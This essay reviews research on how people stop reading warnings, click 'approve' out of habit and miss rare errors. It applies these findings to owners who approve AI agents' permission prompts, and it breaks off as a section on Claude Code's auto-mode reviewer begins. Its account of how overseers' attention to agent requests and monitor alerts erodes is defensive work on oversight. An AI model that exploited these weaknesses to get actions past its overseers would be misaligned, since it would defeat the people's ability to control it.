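People can be habituated to a warning they have never seen if it looks like something they see all the time. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested this online with 600 people, who sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue". At some point a different message appeared instead, apparently from the website that had supplied the picture. Half saw it after the first picture, before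 any score box, and the other half saw it after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14 score boxes.

Four of the messages were about security. Two of them looked much like the score box, and the other two looked quite different. The percentages below follow from the odds that Vance and colleagues report.

| Message | Similar to the score box? | Clicked through with no score boxes before it | Clicked through after 14 score boxes |
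|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Very | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser add-on | Fairly | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program file | No | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | No | 13% | 8% |

Participants clicked through the two similar messages, the location request and the add-on request, more often if they had already seen the score boxes. The result is fairly solid for the location request but borderline for the add-on request, where it is significant only in a one-sided test. Many of those who saw the add-on request late said afterwards that they hadn't noticed it, and they were far more likely to say this than people who had seen one of the dissimilar messages at the same point.

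To rule out tiredness, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. Those who saw the duck after 14 score boxes took about as long to dismiss it as those who saw it at the start, so people had not simply become faster at dismissing everything. But response times for the location request fell from roughly 4.2 to 3.1 seconds.

The role of similarity is less certain than the table suggests, because the messages differed in content as well as appearance. A request to save a program file made little sense in a task about Batman pictures, and people may have refused it for that reason, regardless of how many boxes they had seen. Responses to that message became somewhat faster after the score boxes (p = 0.02), although Vance and colleagues count this as no change. They also acknowledge that participants may have become absorbed in the task or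 learned where to click. Learning where to click is closer to habit, which is a separate process.

An agent's permission prompts can be even more alike than the messages in this experiment. If the agent uses the same dialog to ask whether it may list a folder and whether it may delete one, only a few words distinguish the harmless request from the dangerous one. Each harmless request the owner approves then makes her a little less likely to notice the dangerous one.

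Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its text. According to Vance and colleagues, only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up that compared four frequencies, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed by a factor of three. Vance and colleagues criticize such experiments for showing far more warnings in a short session than people normally see. That objection is fair for browser warnings, but an AI agent can easily produce prompts at that rate.

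One remedy is to make dangerous requests look different from routine ones. In December 2025 the same research group published a longer paper, also called *The Fog of Warnings*, with two further field experiments and another brain-imaging study (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2025). They report that habituation spread less when security warnings differed from everyday notifications in appearance or in how the user had to respond. They add that it can spread even when people know which message is the warning. These findings support the 2019 result but are not an independent replication, since all five authors also worked on the earlier study.

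When a special dialog for dangerous requests appears, the owner learns that the request is not routine, which a warning that changes every time can't convey. This works only while the dialog remains rare. If an assistant shows it for every file it touches, people will soon stop noticing it.

### Habituation or judgement?

Some people notice a warning and decide to continue anyway. In browser data, they can be hard to distinguish from people who have stopped noticing it. Vance and colleagues highlight a finding from *Alice in Warningland*, by Akhawe and Felt (2013), that users heeded the most common SSL error least and dismissed it fastest. Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of "warning fatigue", but the same pattern would appear if users had learned from experience that this error was usually a false alarm.

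How quickly people dismiss a warning also doesn't show whether they ignored it or recognized it as a false alarm. *Spotted* (2015), a press report on the brain-imaging research, mentions a study in which people clicked through half of all SSL warnings in less than two seconds. That is too short to read an unfamiliar warning, but long enough to recognize one that has repeatedly been a false alarm.

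People who blame repetition for ignoring a warning aren't always describing habituation. Vance and colleagues list an experiment by Krol and colleagues (2012) in which 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download. Of these, 56% said later that they ignored it because they saw warnings every day. These people probably noticed the warning and decided it wasn't worth heeding. A more conspicuous design would not restore their lost trust in warnings.

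Other people think about a warning but misjudge the risk. Sunshine and colleagues (2009) showed participants SSL warnings on a library's website and on a bank's. Some correctly judged the risk at the library and then, as Vance and colleagues recount, wrongly assumed that the risk at the bank was the same. They needed an explanation of why the bank warning signaled more danger, which a red background or a jiggling box would not have provided.

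Firefox users have a low click-through rate for malware and phishing warnings, which suggests that people still notice some browser warnings. Habituation would predict a low rate for warnings this rare, but users may simply have taken the danger seriously.

Changing the text of a familiar prompt, as Bravo-Lillo and colleagues did, separates these explanations better than counting clicks. If the owner approved the new text and can describe the request, she made a judgement, good or bad. If she can't, she probably never read it, either because she no longer noticed the prompt or because she clicked "approve" before she reached the text.

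## How clicking "approve" becomes automatic

A business owner who notices every approval box may still click "approve" out of habit. Vance and colleagues distinguish habit from habituation in an appendix to their 2018 study. Habituation is the loss of a response, and it happens without the person doing anything. A habit is a response a person gains by pairing an action with a cue because the action got her what she wanted. In the sequence from a warning to the user's behavior, habituation weakens the first stage, attention, while habit takes over the last stage, the action.

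Changing a warning's appearance may regain the owner's attention, but the "approve" button stays in the same place, so she can still click it by habit.

### How the habit forms

The assistant stops and shows an approval box. The owner clicks "approve", the box disappears and work resumes at once. By the end of the day this has happened forty times, always with the same cue, action and immediate reward.

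Approving a request rewards the user by letting the work continue, even if the request was harmful, because the damage usually appears later, if she ever discovers it. If she rejects the request, the work stays stopped, and she may have to explain to the assistant what she wants instead. She therefore learns to approve requests rather than evaluate them. *Bridging the Gap*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, describes the same incentive in ordinary computer warnings: if one option lets people carry on, they might choose it every time, especially when they don't understand the risk. Experts also dismiss warnings that they understand but consider unimportant.

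Repetition makes the click faster as well as more likely. Psychologists often describe the effect of practice on speed with a power law:

T = a + bN^(−c)

Here *T* is the time a person needs to perform an action for the *N*th time. The constant *a* is the time that no amount of practice can remove, such as moving the mouse to the button. The constant *b* is the extra time the first attempt takes, and *c* determines how quickly practice reduces it. With invented values of *a* = 0.5 seconds, *b* = 5.5 seconds and *c* = 0.5, the owner's response times would be:

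| Prompt number | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to respond | 6.00 | 3.25 | 1.88 | 1.05 | 0.78 |

Most of the speedup comes early. If reading the request takes at least two seconds, she can't be reading all of it from the 14th prompt on. The formula describes only speed, so it can't show which steps a person has dropped. Some of the speedup may come from harmless practice, such as learning where the file name appears in the box. Practice reduces *b* but not *a*, so a designer has to make any step that the user must always perform part of *a*.

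### Two clicks become one gesture

Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, argued that a confirmation step soon stops working if people always answer it the same way. A person who always clicks "OK" after "Delete" learns the two clicks as a single gesture, so she confirms without reconsidering whether to delete. Raskin preferred to let people undo their actions.

Automatic approval is a worse problem with AI agents in one respect. Someone who deletes a file herself has already decided to delete something when the confirmation appears. When an agent asks to delete a file, the owner's click may be the only decision a person makes, so if she clicks automatically, the file may be deleted without anyone having decided to delete it.

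Habit can override a person's intention. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman distinguished slips, in which people do something they didn't intend, from mistakes, in which they carry out a bad plan correctly. In one common kind of slip, a familiar sequence of actions takes over from a less familiar one that starts the same way. The psychologist James Reason added that such slips tend to occur during routine work, when people's attention is elsewhere at the moment they need to depart from the routine.

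Suppose the owner would never knowingly let her assistant email the whole customer list to a supplier. The request appears while she is thinking about a phone call, and she clicks "approve" as she did the last thirty times. If someone had asked her a minute earlier, she would have said no. Training her to recognize dangerous requests won't prevent this slip, because she already recognizes them when she pays attention.

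### Habits learned on other software

Even an agent's first prompt may trigger a habit the user formed with other software. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested this on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Each user saw one of twelve versions of a typical consent dialog, which differed in features such as the politeness of the request and the wording of the buttons. The more the dialog looked like the long license agreements people have to accept before installing a program, the more readily users accepted it.

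In Böhme and Köpsell's study, polite wording and buttons that presented a voluntary choice made people less likely to consent, although earlier work in social psychology suggested that polite requests win more agreement. Böhme and Köpsell think politeness does help slightly, but that a stronger effect hides it, because a dialog that doesn't look like a license agreement doesn't trigger the usual automatic acceptance. To tell automatic answers from considered ones, the researchers looked at how quickly people responded and whether they opened the online help.

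The experiment was large and took place in a real setting, so it is good evidence that a dialog's appearance affects consent. It is less certain that habit explains the effect. Some users may have thought about the dialog and wrongly concluded, because it looked like a license agreement, that they had to accept it to use the tool. Either way, the advice for designers is to avoid making a real choice look like a formality.

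### The Therac-25

People using the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine, also formed habits of this kind. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

In the original design, the operator set up the machine by hand in the treatment room, then typed the settings and the prescription at a console outside. The software allowed treatment only if the typed settings matched the actual ones. Operators complained that the typing took too long. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article, the manufacturer changed the software before it installed the first machine, so that operators could copy the settings from the treatment room by pressing the return key. They could then complete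 the form with a quick series of returns. The software still compared the settings, but the copied ones always matched because they came from the machine itself.

Operators also got used to pressing "P" to proceed after the machine's frequent faults. A less serious fault only paused the machine, and the operator could resume this way up to five times before the machine required a full reset. The error message was often only the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual didn't explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

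An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the machine's malfunctions, most of which did not involve patient safety. She had also learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. Her testimony suggests habituation and complacency as well as habit, and all three would have led her to press the same key.

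Leveson and Turner also describe a typical slip before one of the accidents. An experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, because most treatments used X-rays and she was used to typing it. She noticed, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to keep the other values.

The case is strong evidence of how a workplace can teach people to press "continue", but it does not prove that habit caused the overdoses. Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue" in the accidents, although they count the return key among the features that made the machine easier to use but conflicted with safety. The evidence that more careful operators would have saved the patients is much weaker, because even an operator who studied every message could not have learned from an unexplained number that a patient was in danger.

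### Making the answer depend on the request

A habit requires a response that stays the same. If the correct response depends on what the prompt contains, the user has to look at the prompt first. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several dialogs based on this idea, and others that only highlighted the important text or made people wait.

In the first experiment, researchers paid online workers to review three games. The third was on a website the researchers secretly ran, where an imitation Windows dialog asked for permission to install a browser plugin. The dialog listed the publisher as Microsoft for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. It came in twelve designs, and 2,277 people reached it.

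Another experiment tested the designs under heavy repetition. The researchers asked 872 people to answer as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. At first "yes" was the only button that worked, and a line of text merely counted the dialogs so far. Later the line changed to tell participants that they could press "No" to finish early. Few people noticed the change in an ordinary dialog, as described earlier, but some other designs did much better:

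| Design | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from Microsoft | Noticed the changed text at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 61% | 63% | 14% |
| Key text in yellow on black | 39% | 65% | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a five-second wait | 31% | 60% | 59% |
| User must retype the key text | 32% | 60% | 73% |

With the ordinary dialog, people installed the suspicious plugin almost as often as the genuine one, so the publisher's name hardly influenced them. Having to retype the name cut suspicious installations roughly in half and had little effect on genuine ones. The yellow text also worked well for people who saw it once, but after many repetitions it was no better than the ordinary dialog.

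People who saw the quicker dialogs got through more of them, but their extra practice in ignoring the text doesn't explain the gap, because a separate group that saw the ordinary dialog only 22 times did no better (13%). Annoyance might explain part of it because, as Bravo-Lillo and colleagues acknowledge, people stuck with a slow dialog had more reason to try the "No" button as soon as it worked.

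Another advantage of the retyping design was that the line of text included the running count, so participants had to type something different each time. If the dialog had always asked for the same word, they could have learned to type it automatically.

In a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues varied how often people saw the dialog. They found that repetition also weakened some of the designs meant to attract attention, but not the two that forced people to interact with the changing text.

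One design in the 2013 study required people to move the mouse across the key text before they could continue. The median first attempt took 37 seconds because most people had to learn what to do, but with practice the median fell below five. Even then, the step added three or four seconds to each dialog. In the practice formula, *b* had mostly disappeared, leaving *a*, which still included the time needed to move the mouse across the text.

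Making people read a warning doesn't make them heed it. Of the 96 people who had to retype the suspicious publisher's name to install the plugin, 31 did so. Afterwards, 23 of them correctly picked "Miicr0s0ft" from a list of publishers, so they had seen the odd spelling and continued anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said their antivirus software would protect them. The other eight couldn't identify the name they had just typed, which shows that a person can copy text without taking it in.

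### Orders for the wrong patient

Hospitals have tested similar dialogs in real work, over months and years. A doctor with several records open may be interrupted, return to the wrong record and order a drug or scan for the wrong person. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, estimated that this happened 5,246 times in four hospitals in 2009. They searched for orders that someone placed, promptly withdrew, then placed again for a different patient. Of the 223 such events they checked, 170 were wrong-patient orders.

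A randomized trial included 4,028 doctors and other staff who place orders, and covered 901,776 ordering sessions. One group worked as before. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a second group saw the patient's name, gender and age and confirmed them with a single click, while a third had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open.

The single click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% (plausible range 2% to 28%), and entering the details reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). These ranges don't overlap, so the advantage of entering the details is unlikely to be due to chance.

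The reason entering the details worked better is less clear. A doctor who is thinking of one patient while another's record is open may enter the first patient's initials and discover the mismatch. But the step also added 6.6 seconds to each session, and any pause of that length might have helped.

A study of an enforced pause suggests that time does account for some of the effect. In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) introduced a dialog in five emergency departments that made staff wait 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% (from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch), and two years later the rate was still 24.8% lower than before the change. The study did not assign departments at random, but the initial reduction held up against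 a comparison group of hospital inpatients.

These results count against the strongest form of Raskin's argument. A fixed confirmation still had some effect after thousands of repetitions, and the version with a delay kept most of its effect for two years. By contrast, students in the phone experiment became much worse at refusing risky apps within three weeks. Doctors may have paid more attention because a wrong order can hurt someone and because each new patient gave them different details to look at.

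The cost in time was small for each dialog and large in total:

| What staff had to do | Reduction in wrong-patient orders | Time cost |
|---|---|---|
| Click once to confirm (Adelman and colleagues) | 16% (odds) | Not given |
| Enter initials, gender and age (Adelman and colleagues) | 40% (odds) | 6.6 seconds per session |
| Wait 2.5 seconds, then confirm (Green and colleagues) | 30%, and 24.8% after two years | 4.2 seconds per dialog |

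Green and colleagues calculate that their dialog used 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each wrong-patient order it prevented, or nearly 1,300 dialogs at 4.2 seconds each. Spread over a department, that time averaged 2.1 minutes per shift.

A smaller test at a hospital in the Bronx found a similar benefit. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that near-miss orders fell by 35% in eight weeks when the hospital asked emergency staff to enter the patient's initials and year of birth. Entering the details added 6.2 seconds per session at first, but only 4.0 seconds for staff more familiar with the system.

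All of these figures are based only on orders that someone noticed and corrected, a limitation The Hospitalist points out in Green's study. The errors that nobody noticed are more dangerous, and the dialogs might have prevented a larger or smaller share of them.

Some of the same benefit may come without asking for any response. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* analyzed more than 2.5 million orders for 71,851 patients and found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed the patient's photograph. The photograph took no extra time. The study was not randomized, so patients with photographs may have differed from the others in ways that also affected errors. But Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, consider the evidence strong enough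 for US national guidance to recommend photographs. They also cite a simulation in which staff realized sooner that they were in the wrong record when it included a photograph.

The photograph is a passive signal, like the phishing warning described earlier, which did almost nothing. The photograph probably worked better because a face is specific to the patient and the doctor can recognize it at a glance, whereas a generic warning is only a reminder to be careful.

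### How people get around the extra step

Typing a patient's initials, like typing a fixed word such as "DELETE", can become routine if a doctor keeps opening the order screen for the same patient all afternoon.

People can also get around a typed confirmation by pasting. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues disabled pasting in their retyping dialog so that people couldn't copy the publisher's name without looking at it. If an ordinary program asks for a folder's name and displays that name just above the box, the user can copy and paste it in about a second.

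An enforced wait is easier still to evade, because the software can't detect whether the owner spends it reading. Longer waits don't solve this. In a further experiment with 573 people, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues compared delays of five and ten seconds on a dialog that requested access either to a harmless website cookie or to every file on the computer. With the longer delay, the share of people who granted access to all their files fell from 27% to 19%, but the share who allowed the harmless cookie also fell, from 36% to 24%. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the percentages are imprecise. Still, the extra five seconds seem to have discouraged people from approving either request, without making them better at telling the two apart.

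Retyping had a similar drawback in that experiment. It reduced approvals of the dangerous request from 51% to 7%, but it also reduced approvals of the harmless one from 57% to 23%. Retyping had barely affected harmless requests in the installation experiment, so this drawback may depend on how much people want what they get by approving.

People who need to get past a check to do their jobs often find a way that defeats its purpose. Weatherford and colleagues describe hospital staff who scan a copy of a patient's wristband away from the bedside, which passes the barcode check without confirming who is in the bed. When some hospitals limited staff to one open patient record at a time, staff used colleagues' logins or gave orders verbally. The revised guidance no longer recommends that limit, because a randomized trial and several other studies found it did not reduce errors.

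A better check on an AI agent's payments would require the owner to enter the amount from the supplier's invoice. The software could compare her entry with the amount the agent is about to pay, and stop the payment if they differ. The amounts vary, so she can't learn a fixed response, and she has to consult the invoice rather than the agent's summary. The prompt must not display the agent's figure, because she would probably copy it, and the software would then compare the number with itself, as the Therac-25's did after the return key change.

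## Why reviewers check less when errors are rare

A business owner who reads every request and chooses her answer deliberately may still check too little because she doesn't expect to find anything wrong. She might approve a payment without opening the invoice, for example. Psychologists studied this problem, sometimes called automation complacency, in pilots, airport screeners and doctors long before AI agents existed. A related problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. An owner with this bias might open the invoice, see that the amount differs from the assistant's figure, and approve the assistant's figure anyway.

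Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both complacency and automation bias through attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Someone who trusts the automation puts her attention where it seems more useful. The same explanation fits automation bias if she looks at an amount that conflicts with the automated output but doesn't take it in.

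### Twenty minutes in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a PC in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the researchers measured how many of these the participants caught. The routine's reliability stayed either low or high throughout for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

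After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so a good record can't be the whole explanation. Predictable behavior may be enough to make people stop watching. The problem disappeared when people had nothing else to do, but a business owner nearly always has other work, which is why she uses an assistant.

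### Rare errors and the threshold for saying "wrong"

Reliable automation also makes errors rare, and people miss rare things more often than common ones, even without automation. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for targets in simulated baggage images. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

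They could have become worse at recognizing targets, or they could have started to demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by looking at false alarms as well as hits. In a review of AI requests, the hit rate is the catch rate and the false alarm rate is the rate of wrongful rejection. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well a person can tell wrong items from acceptable ones:

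d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The person's *threshold* for saying "wrong" comes from the same two rates:

threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A positive threshold means she leans toward answering "fine". The hit rates in the table below match Wolfe and colleagues' figures, but the false alarm rates are invented to show the difference.

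| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are common | 93% | 15% | 2.5 | −0.2 |
| Errors are rare and the threshold rises | 70% | 2.4% | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Errors are rare and sensitivity falls | 70% | 47% | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Real searchers behave much more like the middle row. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold was 1.8 standard deviations higher (plausible range 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which is compatible with no difference. Individual experiments sometimes find a drop in sensitivity. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports one, but it was far smaller than the change in threshold.

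The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which often happens when journals publish striking results and leave out dull ones. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the qualifying comparisons. But there is little doubt about the direction of the shift, and expertise doesn't seem to prevent it, since professional screeners and radiologists showed no reliable difference from novices. Targets are also very rare in their real work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts breast cancer at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America.

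The shift was larger when researchers told people after every answer whether they had been right. Repeatedly hearing "correct, nothing there" probably teaches people how rare the targets are. Reviewers of AI work seldom get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the shift among them. But an approved request that causes no visible trouble may have a similar effect on the owner.

Attention still plays a part. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and on displays with a target,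 the 10% group reported more wandering. In statistical models that included mind wandering, rarity often added little.

The title slightly overstates the evidence. Mind wandering raised both misses and false alarms, but rarity usually lowers false alarms, so mind wandering can't explain the whole pattern. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably also has a direct effect.

Some misses resemble the habitual responses described in the previous section. A person who has pressed "no" a hundred times may press it again before she registers what she saw. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people seldom missed rare targets when they could correct their answers, which is a good reason to give reviewers an undo button.

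### What a better AI does to the errors that remain

If reviewers raise their threshold for flagging errors as errors become rare, improving an AI system makes each remaining error more likely to get past them. Suppose people missed errors in AI work at the same rates as Wolfe and colleagues' searchers missed targets in bags. Out of 1,000 items from a terrible system, 500 would be wrong and reviewers would miss 35 of them (7%). Out of 1,000 from a much better system, 10 would be wrong and reviewers would miss 3 (30%).

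The better system is still far safer, since 3 errors get through instead of 35. The share of all items that are wrong and get through is the base rate times the miss rate, so halving the base rate reduces that share unless the miss rate at least doubles. But a company that measured a miss rate of 7% when errors were common, and assumed it still held, would expect 0.7 missed errors per 1,000 items from the new system and get more than four times as many.

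Adding reviewers may not restore the catch rate, because rarity biases them all in the same direction. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate further.

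The reason is arithmetic. If each of three independent reviewers misses a share *m* of errors, the majority misses:

*m*³ + 3*m*²(1 − *m*)

When three independent reviewers each miss 30% of errors, a majority vote misses 22%. When each misses 60%, the majority vote misses 65%. Letting any one reviewer stop the action would reduce that 65% to 22%, but a false alarm from any one of them would also stop it.

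### When most warnings are wrong

A checkpoint can also warn too often without cause. Suppose a monitor flags a share *h* of harmful actions and a share *f* of harmless ones. With *b* for the base rate, as before:

share of warnings that are right = *bh* / [*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

A monitor that seems accurate can still give mostly false warnings when harmful actions are rare. For example, if a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, and 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, only about 15% of the warnings are right. If the agent improves until 0.1% of its actions are harmful, fewer than 2% of the warnings are right. As the agent improves, the same monitor therefore seems less reliable to the person who has to answer its warnings.

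Parasuraman and Riley reviewed the research in *Humans and Automation* and found that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect an automated aid. People seem to adjust their responses quite closely to how reliable the alarms are. In an experiment by Bliss and colleagues (1995), about nine in ten participants answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. This works badly when the alarms all look alike. An owner who looks into 15% of the monitor's warnings, chosen more or less at random, finds about 15% of the harmful actions among them, so she stops only one or two of every ten harmful actions even though the monitor flagged nine.

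Poly and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of doctors overriding alerts while prescribing and found average override rates between 46% and 96%. The share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. An override rate is therefore as ambiguous as an approval rate, since a rate of 90% could mean that doctors ignore good advice or that the software gives bad advice.

Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied why clinicians stop accepting alerts, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder a clinician received during a visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. The clinicians' total workload made no difference. Nor did acceptance of newly introduced reminders decline over time, as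 it should have if clinicians had simply become used to them.

### Inattention or reasonable discounting

These findings suggest that clinicians were discounting reminders that told them nothing new. That is reasonable in itself, and the same defense applies to reviewers who check less when errors are rare. An ideal reviewer would reject an item only when the evidence favors "wrong" by more than this factor:

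[(1 − *b*) / *b*] × [cost of a wrongful rejection / cost of a missed error]

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the factor is 1 when half of the items are wrong and 99 when 1% are. With the sensitivity of 2.5 in the earlier table, an ideal reviewer would miss about 72% of errors at the 1% rate, whereas Wolfe and colleagues' searchers missed only 30%. People are too suspicious of rare errors by that standard, but that standard is right only if missing a weapon is no worse than opening a harmless suitcase. If a missed error is 99 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection, the factor returns to 1 and the ideal reviewer misses about 11%. The same high threshold can therefore be sensible for edits to a spreadsheet that the owner can restore but reckless for payments.

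How much checking is worthwhile also depends on how long each check takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works out an example for briefs that an AI model drafts from companies' financial statements. Looking up one line of a statement takes 3 minutes, and a missed error takes up 10 hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so compared with no checking, it saves time overall when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

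The paper then tested another AI model as the reviewer. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Each result comes from 25 defective drafts. On these figures, a single lookup is worthwhile once about 1.6% of drafts are wrong. It is therefore right to check less as errors become rarer, but to check nothing only when they are very rare. The AI reviewer checked more when the stated error rate was higher, but not in the way the paper's theory predicted. This test does not show how people behave.

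The AI reviewer also had an advantage over most people because its instructions included the error rate. The owner has to estimate it from experience, which may be misleading. To be 95% confident that fewer than 4.5% of drafts contain errors, she would need to check about 66 drafts in a row thoroughly and find no errors. Two hundred approvals after a quick glance are weak evidence, because she can't distinguish drafts without errors from drafts whose errors she missed. A reviewer who stops checking for good reasons also stops collecting the evidence she would need to know when to start again.

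### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to have reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two related designs with 199 people, who chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. In the first, people made a choice and could revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. The second showed the suggestion only on request, and the third made people wait for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away.

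Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. These designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may be less useful for the reviewers who most need them.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, raise another objection to having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer. The reviewer still has to work backward from the AI's answer to make sense of it, and because she is already anchored to her own, she may defend a bad guess against good advice. They describe alternatives in which the software presents evidence for and against several options, or asks the reviewer questions, without recommending anything. They report no experiment of their own, so whether these alternatives work better remains open.

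Judgement-first designs also require the reviewer to have enough information to form her own view. An owner can use an invoice to decide what to pay before she sees the assistant's figure, but she can't judge independently whether to run "python3 setup.py".

Reviewers can also say how likely an item is to be wrong instead of answering yes or no. Epping and colleagues tried this in a field experiment with 290 people on a platform where members of the public label medical images for prize money. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. Individual reviewers missed roughly 35% to 40% of cancerous cells with either kind of answer. When nine people's answers were combined, majority votes based on yes/no answers missed 28%, while averaged probabilities, after a statistical correction, missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of around 3%. Nine opinions per item may be affordable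 for medical images, but not for a small firm's supplier payments.

### Planting known errors

Planted errors can measure reviewers' catch rate, and they can also raise it by making errors less rare. Airports use threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test.

In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, reviewers checked images for cancerous cells. A third of the images had known answers, and reviewers learned immediately whether they had judged those correctly. For some reviewers, 20% of the known images showed cancerous cells, the same share as among the images that needed labels. For others, it was 50%. The 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells among the images that needed labels but raised more false alarms. Planting more cancerous images appears to have lowered their threshold for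 reporting cancerous cells, which is worthwhile when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

Planting cases may not work better than simpler methods. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

Changing what people expect also takes many planted errors. If 1% of an agent's requests are harmful, raising the share that the owner sees to 10% requires one planted request for every ten real ones. Raising it to 50% requires nearly as many planted requests as real ones. Each planted request interrupts the owner without advancing the agent's work, and it lengthens a queue that may already be too long.

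Grouping the tests into short sessions takes less effort than spreading them out. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which Wolfe's group inserted a short block of searches with frequent targets and feedback between longer blocks with rare targets and no feedback. Searchers' lower threshold for reporting a target carried over from the short block into the longer ones. An office might therefore use ten minutes of practice in the morning instead of fake requests all day.

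Falsely telling reviewers that they missed errors also makes them catch more, at least for a while. Schwark and colleagues told searchers that they had missed targets that didn't exist, and the searchers then found more of the real ones. In a mammogram task, Kunar and colleagues exaggerated participants' misses so much that the participants began to see cancer too readily. If staff found out that their employer had done this, they might stop trusting any feedback. Honest tests carry a smaller risk of the same kind. An owner who is used to planted requests may mistake a real attack for another test, and she would still reject it but might not report it.

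The kind of error planted also matters. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. People may have different blind spots, but a test with only suspicious additions, such as a strange recipient or an inflated amount, would not show whether the owner notices a missing invoice.

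## What happens at AI agents' permission prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published a planted-error test of the permission prompts in Claude Code. The company was making "auto mode" the default for most subscribers and wanted to show that it was at least as safe as asking the user. In this mode, an automated reviewer allows or blocks each action instead of the user.

### A dangerous command in a coding session

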